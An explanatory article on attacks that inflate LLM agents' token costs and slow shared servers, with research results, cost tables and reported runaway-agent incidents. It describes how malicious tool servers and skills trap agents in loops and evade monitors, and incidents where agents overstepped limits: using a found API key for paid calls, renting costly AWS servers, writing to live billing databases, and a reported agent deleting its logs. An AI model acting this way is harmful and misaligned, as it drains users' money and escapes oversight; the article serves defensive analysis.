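*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an attack through a tool server, the program that receives an agent's tool requests and returns the results. The agent calls the tool for a legitimate reason, but the server presents the job as a procedure with several steps. At each step, the model has to write out a long piece of filler as part of its request. If the model shortens the filler, the server prompts it to try again. After the last step, the server returns the correct result, and the agent answers the user's question.

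The attacker changes only the text that the server shows to the model, so the tool keeps its name and function. A search program tries small changes to the wording and keeps those that reliably produce more steps and longer requests. On one set of queries, a handwritten version of the attack made Qwen-3-32B write 37,425 tokens on average and worked 51.3% of the time. The optimised version raised these figures to 65,273 tokens and 80.5%.

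The tests covered six models, with 261 queries from the ToolBench collection and 203 from BFCL. Each generation had a cap of 16,384 tokens. Average output rose by a factor of 65 to 658. The table shows four of the twelve results, and its last column counts only runs in which the attack worked and the final answer was correct.

| Model and queries | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor | Normal success | Attack worked and answer correct |
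|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

Mistral Large has the highest factor even though its attacked output is the shortest of the twelve, because it normally wrote only 87 tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe success under attack as close to normal. That is fair for Llama-3.3-70B, but the gap between the last two columns reaches 19 percentage points for Llama-DeepSeek-70B. Some of the missing runs may still have given the right answer without becoming long.

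These factors cover only output tokens, so a victim's bill would probably rise by a smaller factor. If Mistral Large's runs started with 2,000 input tokens and cost the same per token as Claude Opus 5.5 without caching, a normal run with one tool call would cost just under 2 cents, mostly for input. An attacked run with six calls would cost about $2, roughly 110 times as much.

Energy use rose about 100- to 560-fold. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, it rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The long runs also took up much of the accelerators' memory and slowed other users' requests.

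### Why caps limited the cost but didn't stop the attack

Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of monitoring these runs, and each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. They asked the models to check their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and they gave complete records of the runs to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. The safety models look for dangerous content, and a tedious procedure that ends in a correct answer contains none. A filter that flags text below a set level of predictability also failed, because that level was based on ordinary tool descriptions and the attack's wording was predictable enough to pass.

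Limits on total tokens and tool calls reduced how much the attack consumed. But it still worked on most models even when the limits were tight, because the server can request fewer steps or less filler and return the real result before the agent reaches the limit. The user then gets a correct answer from a run that used most of what the operator allows.

An operator can't set the token limit at what an easy task normally uses, because harder tasks need more. With a limit of 10,000 output tokens per run, output could grow by a factor of about 115 on Mistral Large's BFCL queries before reaching the limit, but by less than 8 on Seed-32B's ToolBench queries. The limit stops a single run from using a very large number of tokens, but someone still has to notice when a kind of task that normally uses few tokens starts using many more.

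Zhou and colleagues ran the tests in a simulator with made-up tool results, and every query needed only one tool. They warn that results may differ for production agents and for longer tasks with several tools. In particular, many real agents can run code, so they don't have to write out the filler themselves.

### The same idea in a real agent

*Clawdrain* uses much the same procedure against OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The attacker publishes a skill that looks useful, and the victim installs it. The skill's instructions require the agent to pass several rounds of verification, and an accompanying script checks each round before it releases the real result.

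Dong, Lu and colleagues ran the skill in a complete OpenClaw installation with three commercial models. The table compares an ordinary request with the most demanding version of the basic attack, using list prices from July 2026.

| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost factor | Expected result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | 267 → 1,273 | $0.019 → $0.286 | 14.8 | Yes |
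| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | 719 → 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | 343 → 5,333 | $0.187 → $1.011 | 5.4 | No |

The factors are far below those in the simulator, partly because the agents wrote short programs to produce the filler. DeepSeek did this early in the run, and Gemini did it after first writing some of the filler directly. A stronger version of the attack changed one value at every step so that the agent couldn't reuse its earlier filler, but DeepSeek read the new value and updated its program.

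Scripting kept the output short, but the model still had to process its instructions, the installed skills and the history again at each extra step. Almost all of Gemini's extra tokens were input. About 198,000 of its 218,697 input tokens came from a cache. The costs in the table don't include cache discounts, so the actual bill would have been lower.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most expensive run, which cost about a dollar and didn't return the expected result. This was the hardest version of the attack, and the history grew so long that the software had to condense it partway through. The model completed the two easier versions, which cost 74 and 80 cents.

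These factors are approximate because the ordinary and attacked requests were comparable but not identical. They are still better evidence about deployed agents than those from the simulator, because the models had their usual tools and instructions. A user might notice the repeated calls in a chat window but might miss them in a terminal that shows only progress messages, and a scheduled task may run with nobody watching.

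Skills can also make coding agents more expensive. *SkillBloat* (2026) rewrote skills for four combinations of agent and model and kept the most effective versions, which raised token use by an average of 5.4 to 10.2 times. The cost of one very simple task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from $0.21 to $5.41 with GPT-5.5. Capping the output reduced the increase but sometimes prevented the agent from finishing the task.

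### A status check that never finishes

In *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain*, the tool or skill gives the agent made-up, unnecessary work. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) creates a loop with a tool that returns only true information. The victim is a company that sells online software by subscription and includes an agent in the price. The attacker is a customer who may add tools to the agent, subject to the company's review.

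An attacker adds a tool that reports whether a background job, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The attacker then asks the agent to do an ordinary task and confirm that the background job has finished before it stops. The agent stops if the system is quiet enough for the job to finish, but in a busy system new updates keep arriving, so the tool correctly reports that some are still waiting and the agent checks again.

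Yu and colleagues tested which parts of this were necessary. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on a task that involved creating a channel and posting a message. New updates arrived every three seconds, but the system could process only one every four seconds. The agent had a limit of 40 turns.

| Request | State of the system | Median tool calls | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Busy | 4 | Agent finished |
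| Task and confirmation | Quiet | 5 | Agent finished |
| Task and confirmation | Ten updates, then quiet | 37 | Agent finished |
| Task and confirmation | Busy | 40 | Turn limit |
| Task and confirmation, checking only updates present at first check | Busy | 22 | Agent finished |

The agent never used the added tool when the request didn't mention the background job. Without the tool, the confirmation request led to only seven calls. The loop therefore needed the tool, the request and a busy system. Reviewing the tool and the request separately can miss the loop. Five scanners for malicious tools flagged none of the 22 tools tested, and two other detectors flagged one and three of them, respectively.

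The result in the last row suggests a simple fix. The tool can check only whether the system has handled the updates that were waiting at the first check. The agent can then confirm that those updates have been processed and stop, even though new ones keep arriving.

With a limit of 200 turns and a similar tool, the same model made five calls in a quiet system and exactly 200 in a busy one, in all three repetitions. The limit therefore also determined this 40-fold increase. The agent created the channel and posted the message every time, so checking the finished work would have revealed nothing wrong.

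The largest increase in the study was 93.88-fold, from 29 requests to about 2,720, when Claude Sonnet 5 used a simulated set of apps called AppWorld. The agent was limited to 60 interactions with AppWorld, so it must have averaged about 45 requests per interaction. This is possible because AppWorld agents write code, and a limit on the agent's turns doesn't limit how many requests its code sends to other systems.

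This maximum shouldn't be taken as typical, because the researchers selected the tasks and, for some benchmarks, reported the largest count they recorded. Across five sets of business tasks, the geometric mean was 10.3 times for all four models and 4.1 times for Sonnet 5. The researchers also simulated the background job's status, so the experiments don't show how often a real service would stay busy for long enough.

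The number of tool calls is a poor guide to cost here because each status check is short. In a smaller comparison with a 40-turn limit, the attack raised total tokens by a median factor of 8.7 when input was counted each time the model reread it. An estimate that counted repeated input only once gave a factor of 1.6. Neither figure measures money spent, but the gap between them shows how much the added cost depends on caching.

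That comparison included an adapted version of *LoopTrap* (2026), an attack that plants text to interfere with an agent's decision to stop. The adapted attack also made Qwen3.8-27B use all 40 calls on the channel task, but it did so in a quiet system too, and a review of its source code caught it. *OverServe* behaved almost normally in the quiet system, where a company would be most likely to test a new tool. *LoopTrap* itself reports increases in steps and tokens separately for the eight agents it tested, so a short status check isn't treated as equal to a long search.

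### Paying again for old tool results

An attacker can raise the cost of later turns even if the agent calls its tools the normal number of times. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who takes over a service that the agent already uses as a tool. The tool keeps its name and description and still returns the right facts, but it adds padding to its answers. If the software keeps the full result in the history, the account holder pays for the padding again on every later turn.

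A small test with GPT-5.5 shows this. The agent retrieved three pages of a document. When the attacker added about 400 tokens of padding to only the first page, each of the next three model calls read about 400 extra tokens. When every page had that much padding, the calls read 404, 812 and 1,214 extra tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions. In two of them, the software removed the padding before the next call, which eliminated the extra input.

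The larger experiments used 243 runs across six families of models, and most of the attacks also encouraged the agent to keep calling tools. The most prominent result is a ratio of 14,293, which is the input for the whole run divided by the input for its first call. This ratio isn't an amplification factor, because it is also high in ordinary runs. GPT-4o had a median ratio of 36 in normal operation and a maximum of 209. The 200-turn example at the start of this section has a ratio of 10,150 without any attack.

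Among runs with a list price, the 69 attacks cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while nine ordinary runs averaged 1.4 cents. The ordinary runs had a different task, so the difference isn't all due to the attack. In a separate test where both kinds of run had exactly four turns, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%. Most of the danger therefore comes from padding in runs that also become much longer.

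### What happens when the software removes old results

Deleting old results would stop the repeated charges, but agents often need those results later. Zhang and colleagues tested two models, from different providers, on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. With the old results deleted, each model solved only two tasks. When a program replaced each result with a short summary of its facts, they solved 10 and 11. On a different version of the tasks, keeping the full results cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarising them.

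The researchers also built four limits that the software checks before it sends tool results back to the model: the size of the input, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the money spent. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, the limits stopped every attack at all three levels of strictness, and the growth check usually acted first. The researchers then designed seven sequences to test the individual limits, most of them built to get past the growth check. Together, the four limits stopped each sequence before it cost more than 10.5 cents.

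Replayed attacks are weaker evidence than live ones because a recording can't change its behaviour when it hits a limit. The live tests were smaller, but the limits also worked well in them. On one setup, the limits blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish.

The limits caused more trouble for longer legitimate tasks. At the middle level of strictness, the fixed limit on tool calls stopped all 60 workflows of eight to twelve steps at the sixth turn. A revised rule that also depended on how fast the input was growing stopped none of them, though the 10-cent spending limit still stopped seven. In another test, the same spending limit interrupted nine of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten stages, so the account holder paid for most of the work without getting an answer.

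Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public repositories of tool servers and related software, and found at least one of the four limits in only 17. One repository limited cost, and none had all four limits. The agents using those servers may still be protected by the application that runs them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit replied that this application is responsible for what goes back to the model. It is also better placed than a server to enforce a limit, because it sees the results of every tool and decides whether to make another call.

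### What each attacker needs

The attacks differ in how much access they need and how closely the tests resemble a real deployment.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Where the researchers tested it | What it shows about deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking Agents* | The user's message, or an email or file | Mostly emulated tools, with models from 2023 | Little about current models |
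| *Beyond Max Tokens* | The text that a tool server returns and displays | A simulator with one tool per query | How large a loop can become if the agent has no shortcut |
| *OverServe* | A customer's request and an added tool | Selected tasks with simulated status | Tools that pass review can still cause a loop |
| *Clawdrain* | A skill that the victim installs | A full OpenClaw installation with commercial models | Costs can rise 3 to 15 times with ordinary settings |
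| *Persistent Billable State* | The results of a tool already in use | Model services, with tools run by the researchers | Padding returns on later turns unless the software removes it |

The attack in *OverServe* has the narrowest set of targets, because it works only if a company lets customers add tools and also absorbs the cost of heavy use. If customers paid by the token, the attacker would be billed for the attack. The attack in *Clawdrain* works only if a victim installs a skill from a stranger, and a company can limit skills to an approved list. Such a list doesn't help against the attack in *Persistent Billable State*, because the service was trustworthy when the company approved it.

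In all of these experiments, the researchers attacked their own agents and accounts. The studies don't report any real victims or estimate how often such attacks happen. The evidence for the mechanism is much stronger, because the input formula applies to any agent that resends its history, whether a malicious tool or a difficult task causes the extra turns.

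## What happens when an agent runs away without an attacker?

Customers have also run up large charges with agents that nobody was attacking. The table lists five cases from 2026. A spending limit stopped the agent in only one of them, the overnight coding run.

| Case | Sum | What the figure is | What stopped it or brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Reported cloud charges | Somebody noticed |
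| Scan of a hobby network | $6,531.30 | Cloud bill | The operator shut the agent down |
| Overnight coding | Over $700 | Extra credits, on top of a subscription | A spending cap |
| Image and video analysis | About $453 | One day's usage charges from one provider | The operator checked the billing page |
| Weekend coding | $1,000 | Automatic card charge | The user checked his phone |

### Retrying an error that won't go away

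An accounting agent reconciled ledger anomalies for a global financial services company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes the case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on what the consultancy's investigators have seen. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a damaged marker for missing data, and called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

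*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes the sum as a bill, though such a round figure is probably approximate. The total works out to about $3.33 per call, at more than four calls per second. At $4 per million input tokens, a language model call would need over 800,000 input tokens to cost that much. A single loop could hardly make four such calls a second, so either many calls ran at once or the charges were for some other service.

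Retrying makes sense when an error is temporary. If a call fails 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the call fails because the record itself is broken, every attempt will fail. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If a network library, a tool and a scheduler each allow four attempts, one request can lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls before an error reaches the model. The model may then try a slightly different request, which starts the count again.

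Refused permission is another error that retrying can't fix. *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a feature of the coding agent Codex that kept starting sessions to write summaries even though the user had denied it permission to capture the screen. The logs repeatedly recorded the refusal, but new sessions started about once a minute for long periods and appeared to use up the user's allowance.

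Churchill argues that the accounting agent needed a limit that the software checked before every paid call, because a billing dashboard only shows money already spent. The speed of the spending supports this, since at $50,000 an hour, a fifteen-minute delay in acting on an alert costs $12,500. Churchill also says that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem. That may be true of tests that only imitate attackers, but a test with a corrupted record and a broken tool would have recreated the trigger.

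### Waiting, restarting and moving the finish line

An agent can also waste a lot of money without encountering an error. In another forum post, *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a user describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a task that should have been well defined. The run used up the rest of a weekly allowance, at least 80% of the total, then over $700 in extra credits, and produced almost nothing useful.

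According to the agent's explanation afterwards, it was using a scanner to find the files that the task covered while also fixing that scanner. Each improvement changed the list, which grew from 35 file paths to 66, 69, 73 and finally 112. After each change, the agent checked the whole list again. Checking each of the five lists once takes 355 checks, more than three times the 112 needed for the final list alone. Every recheck was reasonable because the list had changed, but the task had no fixed list of files before the work began.

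Waiting can be expensive for a similar reason. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a software company's analysis of its own sessions, examines a mode in which Codex keeps working towards a goal. The software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, so an agent waiting for another job has to keep checking on it. At each check, the model rereads a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens. With a history of 300,000 tokens and one check a minute, an hour of waiting uses 18 million input tokens. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices in the previous section, that would cost $72 without caching, or $3.60 if every token came from the cache.

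Of the 3,808 sessions in the company's archive, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. On average, each used about 72 times as many input tokens as an ordinary session. People probably choose goal mode for longer jobs, so this ratio isn't an amplification factor, but it shows how a few sessions can make up much of a bill.

Sessions can also restart repeatedly. *GPT-5.6*, a user's report from July 2026, describes about 280 session launches in 32 hours without a finished image. One session started 76 times. On one day the software condensed its history 399 times, in some sessions more than a dozen times within a minute. The user found no login, quota, rate-limit or image-generation errors in the logs, so a rule that stops an agent after several errors might never have taken effect. A limit on attempts within each session might also have failed if the count reset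 at every restart.

### Starting more agents

Some agents can start others. OpenAI describes its version as a primary agent that gives parts of a task to subagents, which work in parallel and return their results for it to combine. This can finish a large job sooner, but it also spends money faster. A hundred subagents working at once can spend as much in one minute as a single agent spends in 100 minutes.

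The number of agents grows very quickly if subagents can start their own. When every agent starts b others, the total after d further generations is:

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

With b = 5 and d = 3, that comes to 156 agents. If each one costs 26 cents, like the uncached ten-turn run in the previous section, together they cost $40.56. No single agent does anything unusual, so a limit on each agent's turns or tokens would not detect the problem.

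A fault in how software divides tasks can have this effect on many customers at once. In June 2026, Codex users noticed that their allowances were disappearing, sometimes after one message. OpenAI found several faults acting together, according to *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. Automatic code reviews ran too often, a fault in task splitting created extra subtasks, and the system kept retrying failed work in the background. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

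Some of the reported usage was also wrong, because the system attributed background reviews to the wrong model and counted requests that never finished. The falling allowances are therefore good evidence that something had gone wrong, but not a reliable measure of the extra computation.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, describes a much larger case, in which a request to check a user interface led Codex to start hundreds of child tasks. The $78,000 is an estimate rather than a billed amount. No first-hand account from the user or OpenAI seems to support it, and Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its logs. An agent could plausibly run up costs this way, but the case is poor evidence of how high they can go.

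### Spending through another account

A limit on an agent's own usage doesn't cover what it buys elsewhere. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a 2026 forum post, the operator describes giving ten Codex sessions a large set of images and videos to analyse, with instructions to keep working until they had finished. All ten ran on a ChatGPT subscription, but one wrote programs that called OpenAI's paid API directly, using a key from a configuration file in its working folder. The operator had forbidden it to use ChatGPT's website but had not mentioned the API.

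On 19 July, these programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at an average cost of about 24 cents per request. None of these requests appeared in Codex's request log because separate programs had made them. The programs also used Google's Gemini, but the operator couldn't work out that cost because a live product used the same key. The $453 in the table is therefore less than the full cost.

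The operator says that the session turned to the paid interface after its subscription allowance ran out, but the line numbers in the post suggest a different order. The code for one of the programs appears at the start of the saved transcript, a wait for responses from the paid interface about a quarter of the way through, and the usage-limit message at the end. Unless the transcript is out of order or omits an earlier limit message, the agent was already spending money before it reached the limit. An instruction to stop at the limit would then have been too late, but keeping the key out of the folder would have worked in either case.

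The agent in the hobby-network case bought computing power. Lan Tian, a participant in the network, describes the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). On 9 May 2026 the agent asked to join DN42, a network where enthusiasts practise running internet infrastructure, to build an index of it. The agent's operator had given it a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), and it set up servers there for the scan. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. The AWS bill was $6,531.30, though the operator may have ended up paying a different amount.

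The agent had instructions not to write code in shared repositories without permission, yet it held a key that let it spend thousands of dollars. The key was due to expire the following week, which limited how long the agent could spend money but not how much. The key lacked a cap on the number and size of machines the agent could rent with it.

A token limit would not have been a substitute, because twenty servers at $5 an hour cost $2,400 a day even if the agent writes nothing, and they usually keep running after it stops. More servers would not have made a complete scan possible. The private address range that Lan Tian discusses, fd00::/8, contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Scanning them all at a billion addresses a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, so a useful scan has to focus on addresses that people use.

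Lan Tian also recounts attempts to mislead the agent and to catch it in "tarpits", traps designed to waste an automated visitor's time. The agent's own choices may not account for the whole bill, because it is unclear how much these attempts added.

### When the balance refills itself

A prepaid balance is a hard limit if the service stops when the money runs out. An automatic top-up removes that limit. With a starting balance of B and a refill of R, the most an account can spend after k refills is:

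B + kR

If nothing limits k, there is no maximum. Choosing a smaller refill means more frequent card charges but doesn't reduce the total.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a weekend of coding cost Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, $1,000. He had set his account to add $1,000 whenever its balance ran out, and he discovered the cost when he looked at his phone at dinner. Many of his employees had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

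The headline overstates the waste. Jenkins said only some of the money was wasted, partly through the agent's mistakes and partly because he kept encouraging it in directions he later rejected. He was also directing the work from his phone. This was a milder failure than an agent running unattended, but the top-up still meant he never had to decide whether to pay more.

The operator in the image-analysis case also had automatic top-ups, which charged the card three times during the incident for a total of $329.25. These charges paid for part of the usage, so they aren't additional to the $453. The account had a $600 spending limit, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on top-ups, but the July bill still came to $812.47. The operator concluded that the limits had acted only as notifications. A delay in counting usage could also explain the overrun, and the post doesn't establish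 the cause. In the overnight coding case, the cap did stop the run, but only after it had used over $700.

### How often does this happen?

We can't tell from these reports how often agents run away, because they describe only runs that went wrong. Ten published failures could come from a thousand runs or a billion, since nobody writes an article about an agent that tries three times to process a broken record and then asks for help.

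Relux Works gives a total number of sessions, but its data cover one company's archive and measure token use, not failures. Lichtenberg cites a survey by WitnessAI, a security company, in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. This doesn't measure runaway agents either, because a project can go over budget when people find it useful and use it more than expected.

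The sources are also skewed towards certain kinds of case. Mandiant investigates security incidents, so its clients are more likely than other companies to have had a serious one. All four forum reports come from OpenAI's forum, where complaints about Codex are to be expected, so they don't show that Codex runs away more often than its competitors. The operator in the image-analysis case said Claude Code had always asked before spending money, but that is one person's experience with one set of tasks.

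The causes are often less certain than the costs, which appear on a bill. The explanation for the overnight run came from the agent itself, and a model can give a convincing but wrong account of its own behaviour. In the image-analysis case, the operator had not turned on request logging for the paid interface before the incident and couldn't recover the records afterwards.

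## When does one expensive request slow the service for everyone else?

An agent that runs all weekend costs its owner money, but it may also slow down other customers who share the same accelerators. How much they notice depends mainly on memory. While an accelerator has room for more requests, one very long output delays other people only slightly. Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait, and the server may interrupt some that are already running. (A request can also freeze the server's own program before the model runs at all, as a huge candidate count did in vLLM.)

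### How requests share an accelerator

An accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory to generate a token, but it can use the same weights for many requests at once, so serving software runs requests in batches. In the simplest arrangement, all the requests in a batch start together, and the next batch can't start until the longest output is finished.

Continuous batching removes this wait by revising the batch after every pass through the model, taking out finished requests and adding new ones (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*). Someone with a short question can get an answer while another user's long story is still being generated.

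A long prompt could still pause other users' output if the model processed it in one pass. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* describes chunked prefill, which splits long prompts into pieces and gives priority to requests that are already generating text. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per pass, a 100,000-token prompt takes at least 49 passes, and other users keep receiving tokens in the meantime.

### How many long requests fit in memory

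A running request needs space in the KV cache for every token of its prompt and output so far. The usual formula is:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for the two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the model stores for each token. Layers are the successive stages of the network. Each layer has several key-value heads, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value a head stores. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. A request with 16,384 tokens needs 2 GiB.

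Suppose an accelerator has 80 GiB of memory, and the model's weights and working space take up 24 GiB. The table shows how many requests fit in the remaining 56 GiB.

| Tokens per request | Memory per request | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 MiB | 896 |
| 4,096 | 512 MiB | 112 |
| 16,384 | 2 GiB | 28 |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 3 |

A single request for 28 candidates could fill this accelerator's memory if every output were about 16,000 tokens long. Some models need far more memory per token. An older 13-billion-parameter model that Kwon and colleagues tested needs about 800 KB per token, six times as much.

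Earlier serving software reserved enough memory for the longest possible output as soon as a request started. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held actual tokens. Their program, vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the output grows, so at most one block per sequence is partly empty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 16 tokens as the typical block size, which would be 2 MiB in the example above. A table records where each request's blocks are, so they can be anywhere in memory.

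This wastes very little memory, but there is no longer a guarantee that every request the server has started will have room to finish. If many outputs are longer than expected, memory can run out partway through.

Long outputs also hold their memory for longer. *Justitia* (2025), a paper on scheduling agents, measures a request's cost as the memory it occupies multiplied by the time it occupies it. For p prompt tokens and d output tokens, this comes to:

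pd + d²/2

With a 500-token prompt, a 500-token answer uses 375,000 units and a 16,000-token answer uses 136 million. The second answer is 32 times as long but uses about 363 times as many units.

### What happens when memory runs out

New requests wait in a queue, which vLLM normally serves in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue doesn't fit in the free memory, the scheduler stops there, even if a smaller one further back would fit. Suppose 1 GiB is free and the first request has a 12,000-token prompt, which needs about 1.5 GiB. A 200-token question behind it needs only 25 MiB but has to wait too. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, call this head-of-line blocking.

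Running requests also keep needing new blocks. When none are left, vLLM evicts the most recent request to arrive and frees its memory. The server can copy the evicted request's cache to main memory and bring it back later, or discard the cache and recompute it. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the copy time as the cache's size divided by the connection speed. At 25 GiB a second, moving 2 GiB takes 0.08 seconds in each direction.

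vLLM now recomputes by default. This is faster than generating the text the first time, because the model can process all the existing tokens in parallel. But it uses the accelerator without producing anything new, and a request that loses its memory five times has to go through this five times.

### Why long outputs often do little harm

Wang and colleagues measured how much long outputs delay other users, running a small model in vLLM on one accelerator with a batch size of 16. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself, other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

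They also derive a limit on the delay. If memory is available and the server isn't close to full capacity, one attack request delays another user's first token by at most the time needed to process the attacker's prompt, divided by the batch size. With a processing time of 100 milliseconds and a batch of 16, that is 6.25 milliseconds. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the attacker's output, because the other 15 places keep becoming free as shorter requests finish. If attackers held all 16 places, the limit would no longer apply, and everyone else would have to wait even with plenty of memory left.

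Later tokens slow down because, for each new token, the accelerator has to read the cache, which stores the keys and values of every running request. If it can read 3 terabytes a second, reading a full 56 GiB cache adds about 20 milliseconds to each token for every user.

### An attack on the scheduler

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to make memory run out. The attacker first sends requests with long outputs until the cache is nearly full. Small requests are then enough to keep it full, which keeps the queue blocked and makes the server repeatedly evict and recover other people's work. The attacker can judge how full the cache is from how quickly its own tokens arrive, because everyone's tokens slow down together.

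The table shows how many seconds ordinary users waited, on average, for a first token. The last column uses plain-language requests for long outputs.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Scheduler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

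On Qwen3-8B, requests waited 11 seconds on average under the scheduler attack, but the slowest 1% waited about 400 seconds or more. At the prices the paper assumes, the attack's tokens cost less than a dollar on each of the three models.

Attacks on output length can do serious harm if they happen to fill the server's memory. ExtendAttack made Gemma's users wait about 80 times as long as normal, and on DeepSeek-R1 it did more harm than the plain-language scheduler attack. Both LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused evictions on all three models. Engorgio caused none, and it fits Wang and colleagues' description of output-length attacks as largely ineffective against modern servers.

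Most of the waiting seems to come from the blocked queue. On Gemma, ExtendAttack caused 3,179 evictions and the scheduler attack caused 1,367, but waits under the scheduler attack were nine times as long. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, filling the cache without the second stage raised the average wait to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for the full attack. Sending only the small requests had no effect on the wait, because they never filled the cache.

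More memory weakens the attack. When the researchers spread a model over four accelerators instead of two, users waited much less, and with eight the same attack no longer worked. A length limit also helped. With Llama 3.1, limited to 8,192 tokens in this setup, users waited no longer for the first token, but each later token took 54 milliseconds instead of 32, a 68% increase that the researchers call minimal.

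SGLang, another serving program, has a cache that is easier to fill because it reserves space for up to 4,096 tokens of each request's output before generating it. With the 56 GiB cache above, 112 requests with output limits of at least 4,096 tokens would reserve all the space, even if most of them produced only 200 tokens. In the SGLang tests on Gemma, users waited an average of 267 seconds under LoopLLM and 212 seconds under the scheduler attack.

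The researchers attacked only their own isolated servers, which had no memory quotas and served requests in order of arrival. They also observed a much larger model on a commercial service. Its cache was never more than 63% full in that time, so an attacker would have had to fill the rest first.

### Why tool loops slowed other work

The tool-loop attack by Zhou and colleagues roughly halved the throughput of other work on the same server, although the cache never filled. Wang and colleagues' first test found small delays, but the conditions were different, so the two results may not conflict.

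| Test | KV cache in use | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Long outputs (LoopLLM, first test) | Space left | First token 3–5.7% later, later tokens about 7% slower |
| Tool loops | 35–74% at the peak | 35–66% fewer tokens per second |
| Scheduler attack | Close to full | Average wait of 5 to 98 seconds for a first token |

In the first test, the batch size was fixed, so attack requests replaced ordinary ones. Each remaining ordinary request shared the batch with as many others as before, but some of those now produced longer outputs. In the tool-loop test, the ordinary agent tasks used less than 1% of the cache, leaving almost the whole server free for other work. The attack replaced those tasks with 25 long runs at a time, each generating tens of thousands of tokens. The accelerators then had far more stored text to read on every pass, and probably more requests to process at once.

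Zhou and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. They also tried an attack that lengthens a single output. On Qwen-3-32B, it raised the average length from 638 to 8,743 tokens but reduced the throughput of other work by only 1%. A long output seems to do little harm by itself, but many long runs at once can use up a large share of the server's capacity.

The tests also measured different things. A server can start every answer promptly and still generate all of them at half speed, so an answer that normally takes 15 seconds would take about 30. Neither study measured both first-token delay and throughput while varying the load, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

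### Giving each customer a fair turn

Serving requests in order of arrival favours whoever sends the most. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, propose a scheduler that keeps a running total of each customer's token use. In their tests, each input token adds 1 to the total and each output token adds 2. When space becomes free, the scheduler picks the oldest request from the customer with the lowest total. When a customer returns after a break, the scheduler raises their total to the level of the others, so nobody can save up unused turns and then flood the server.

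For two customers who both always have requests waiting, the difference in service over any period is at most:

2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

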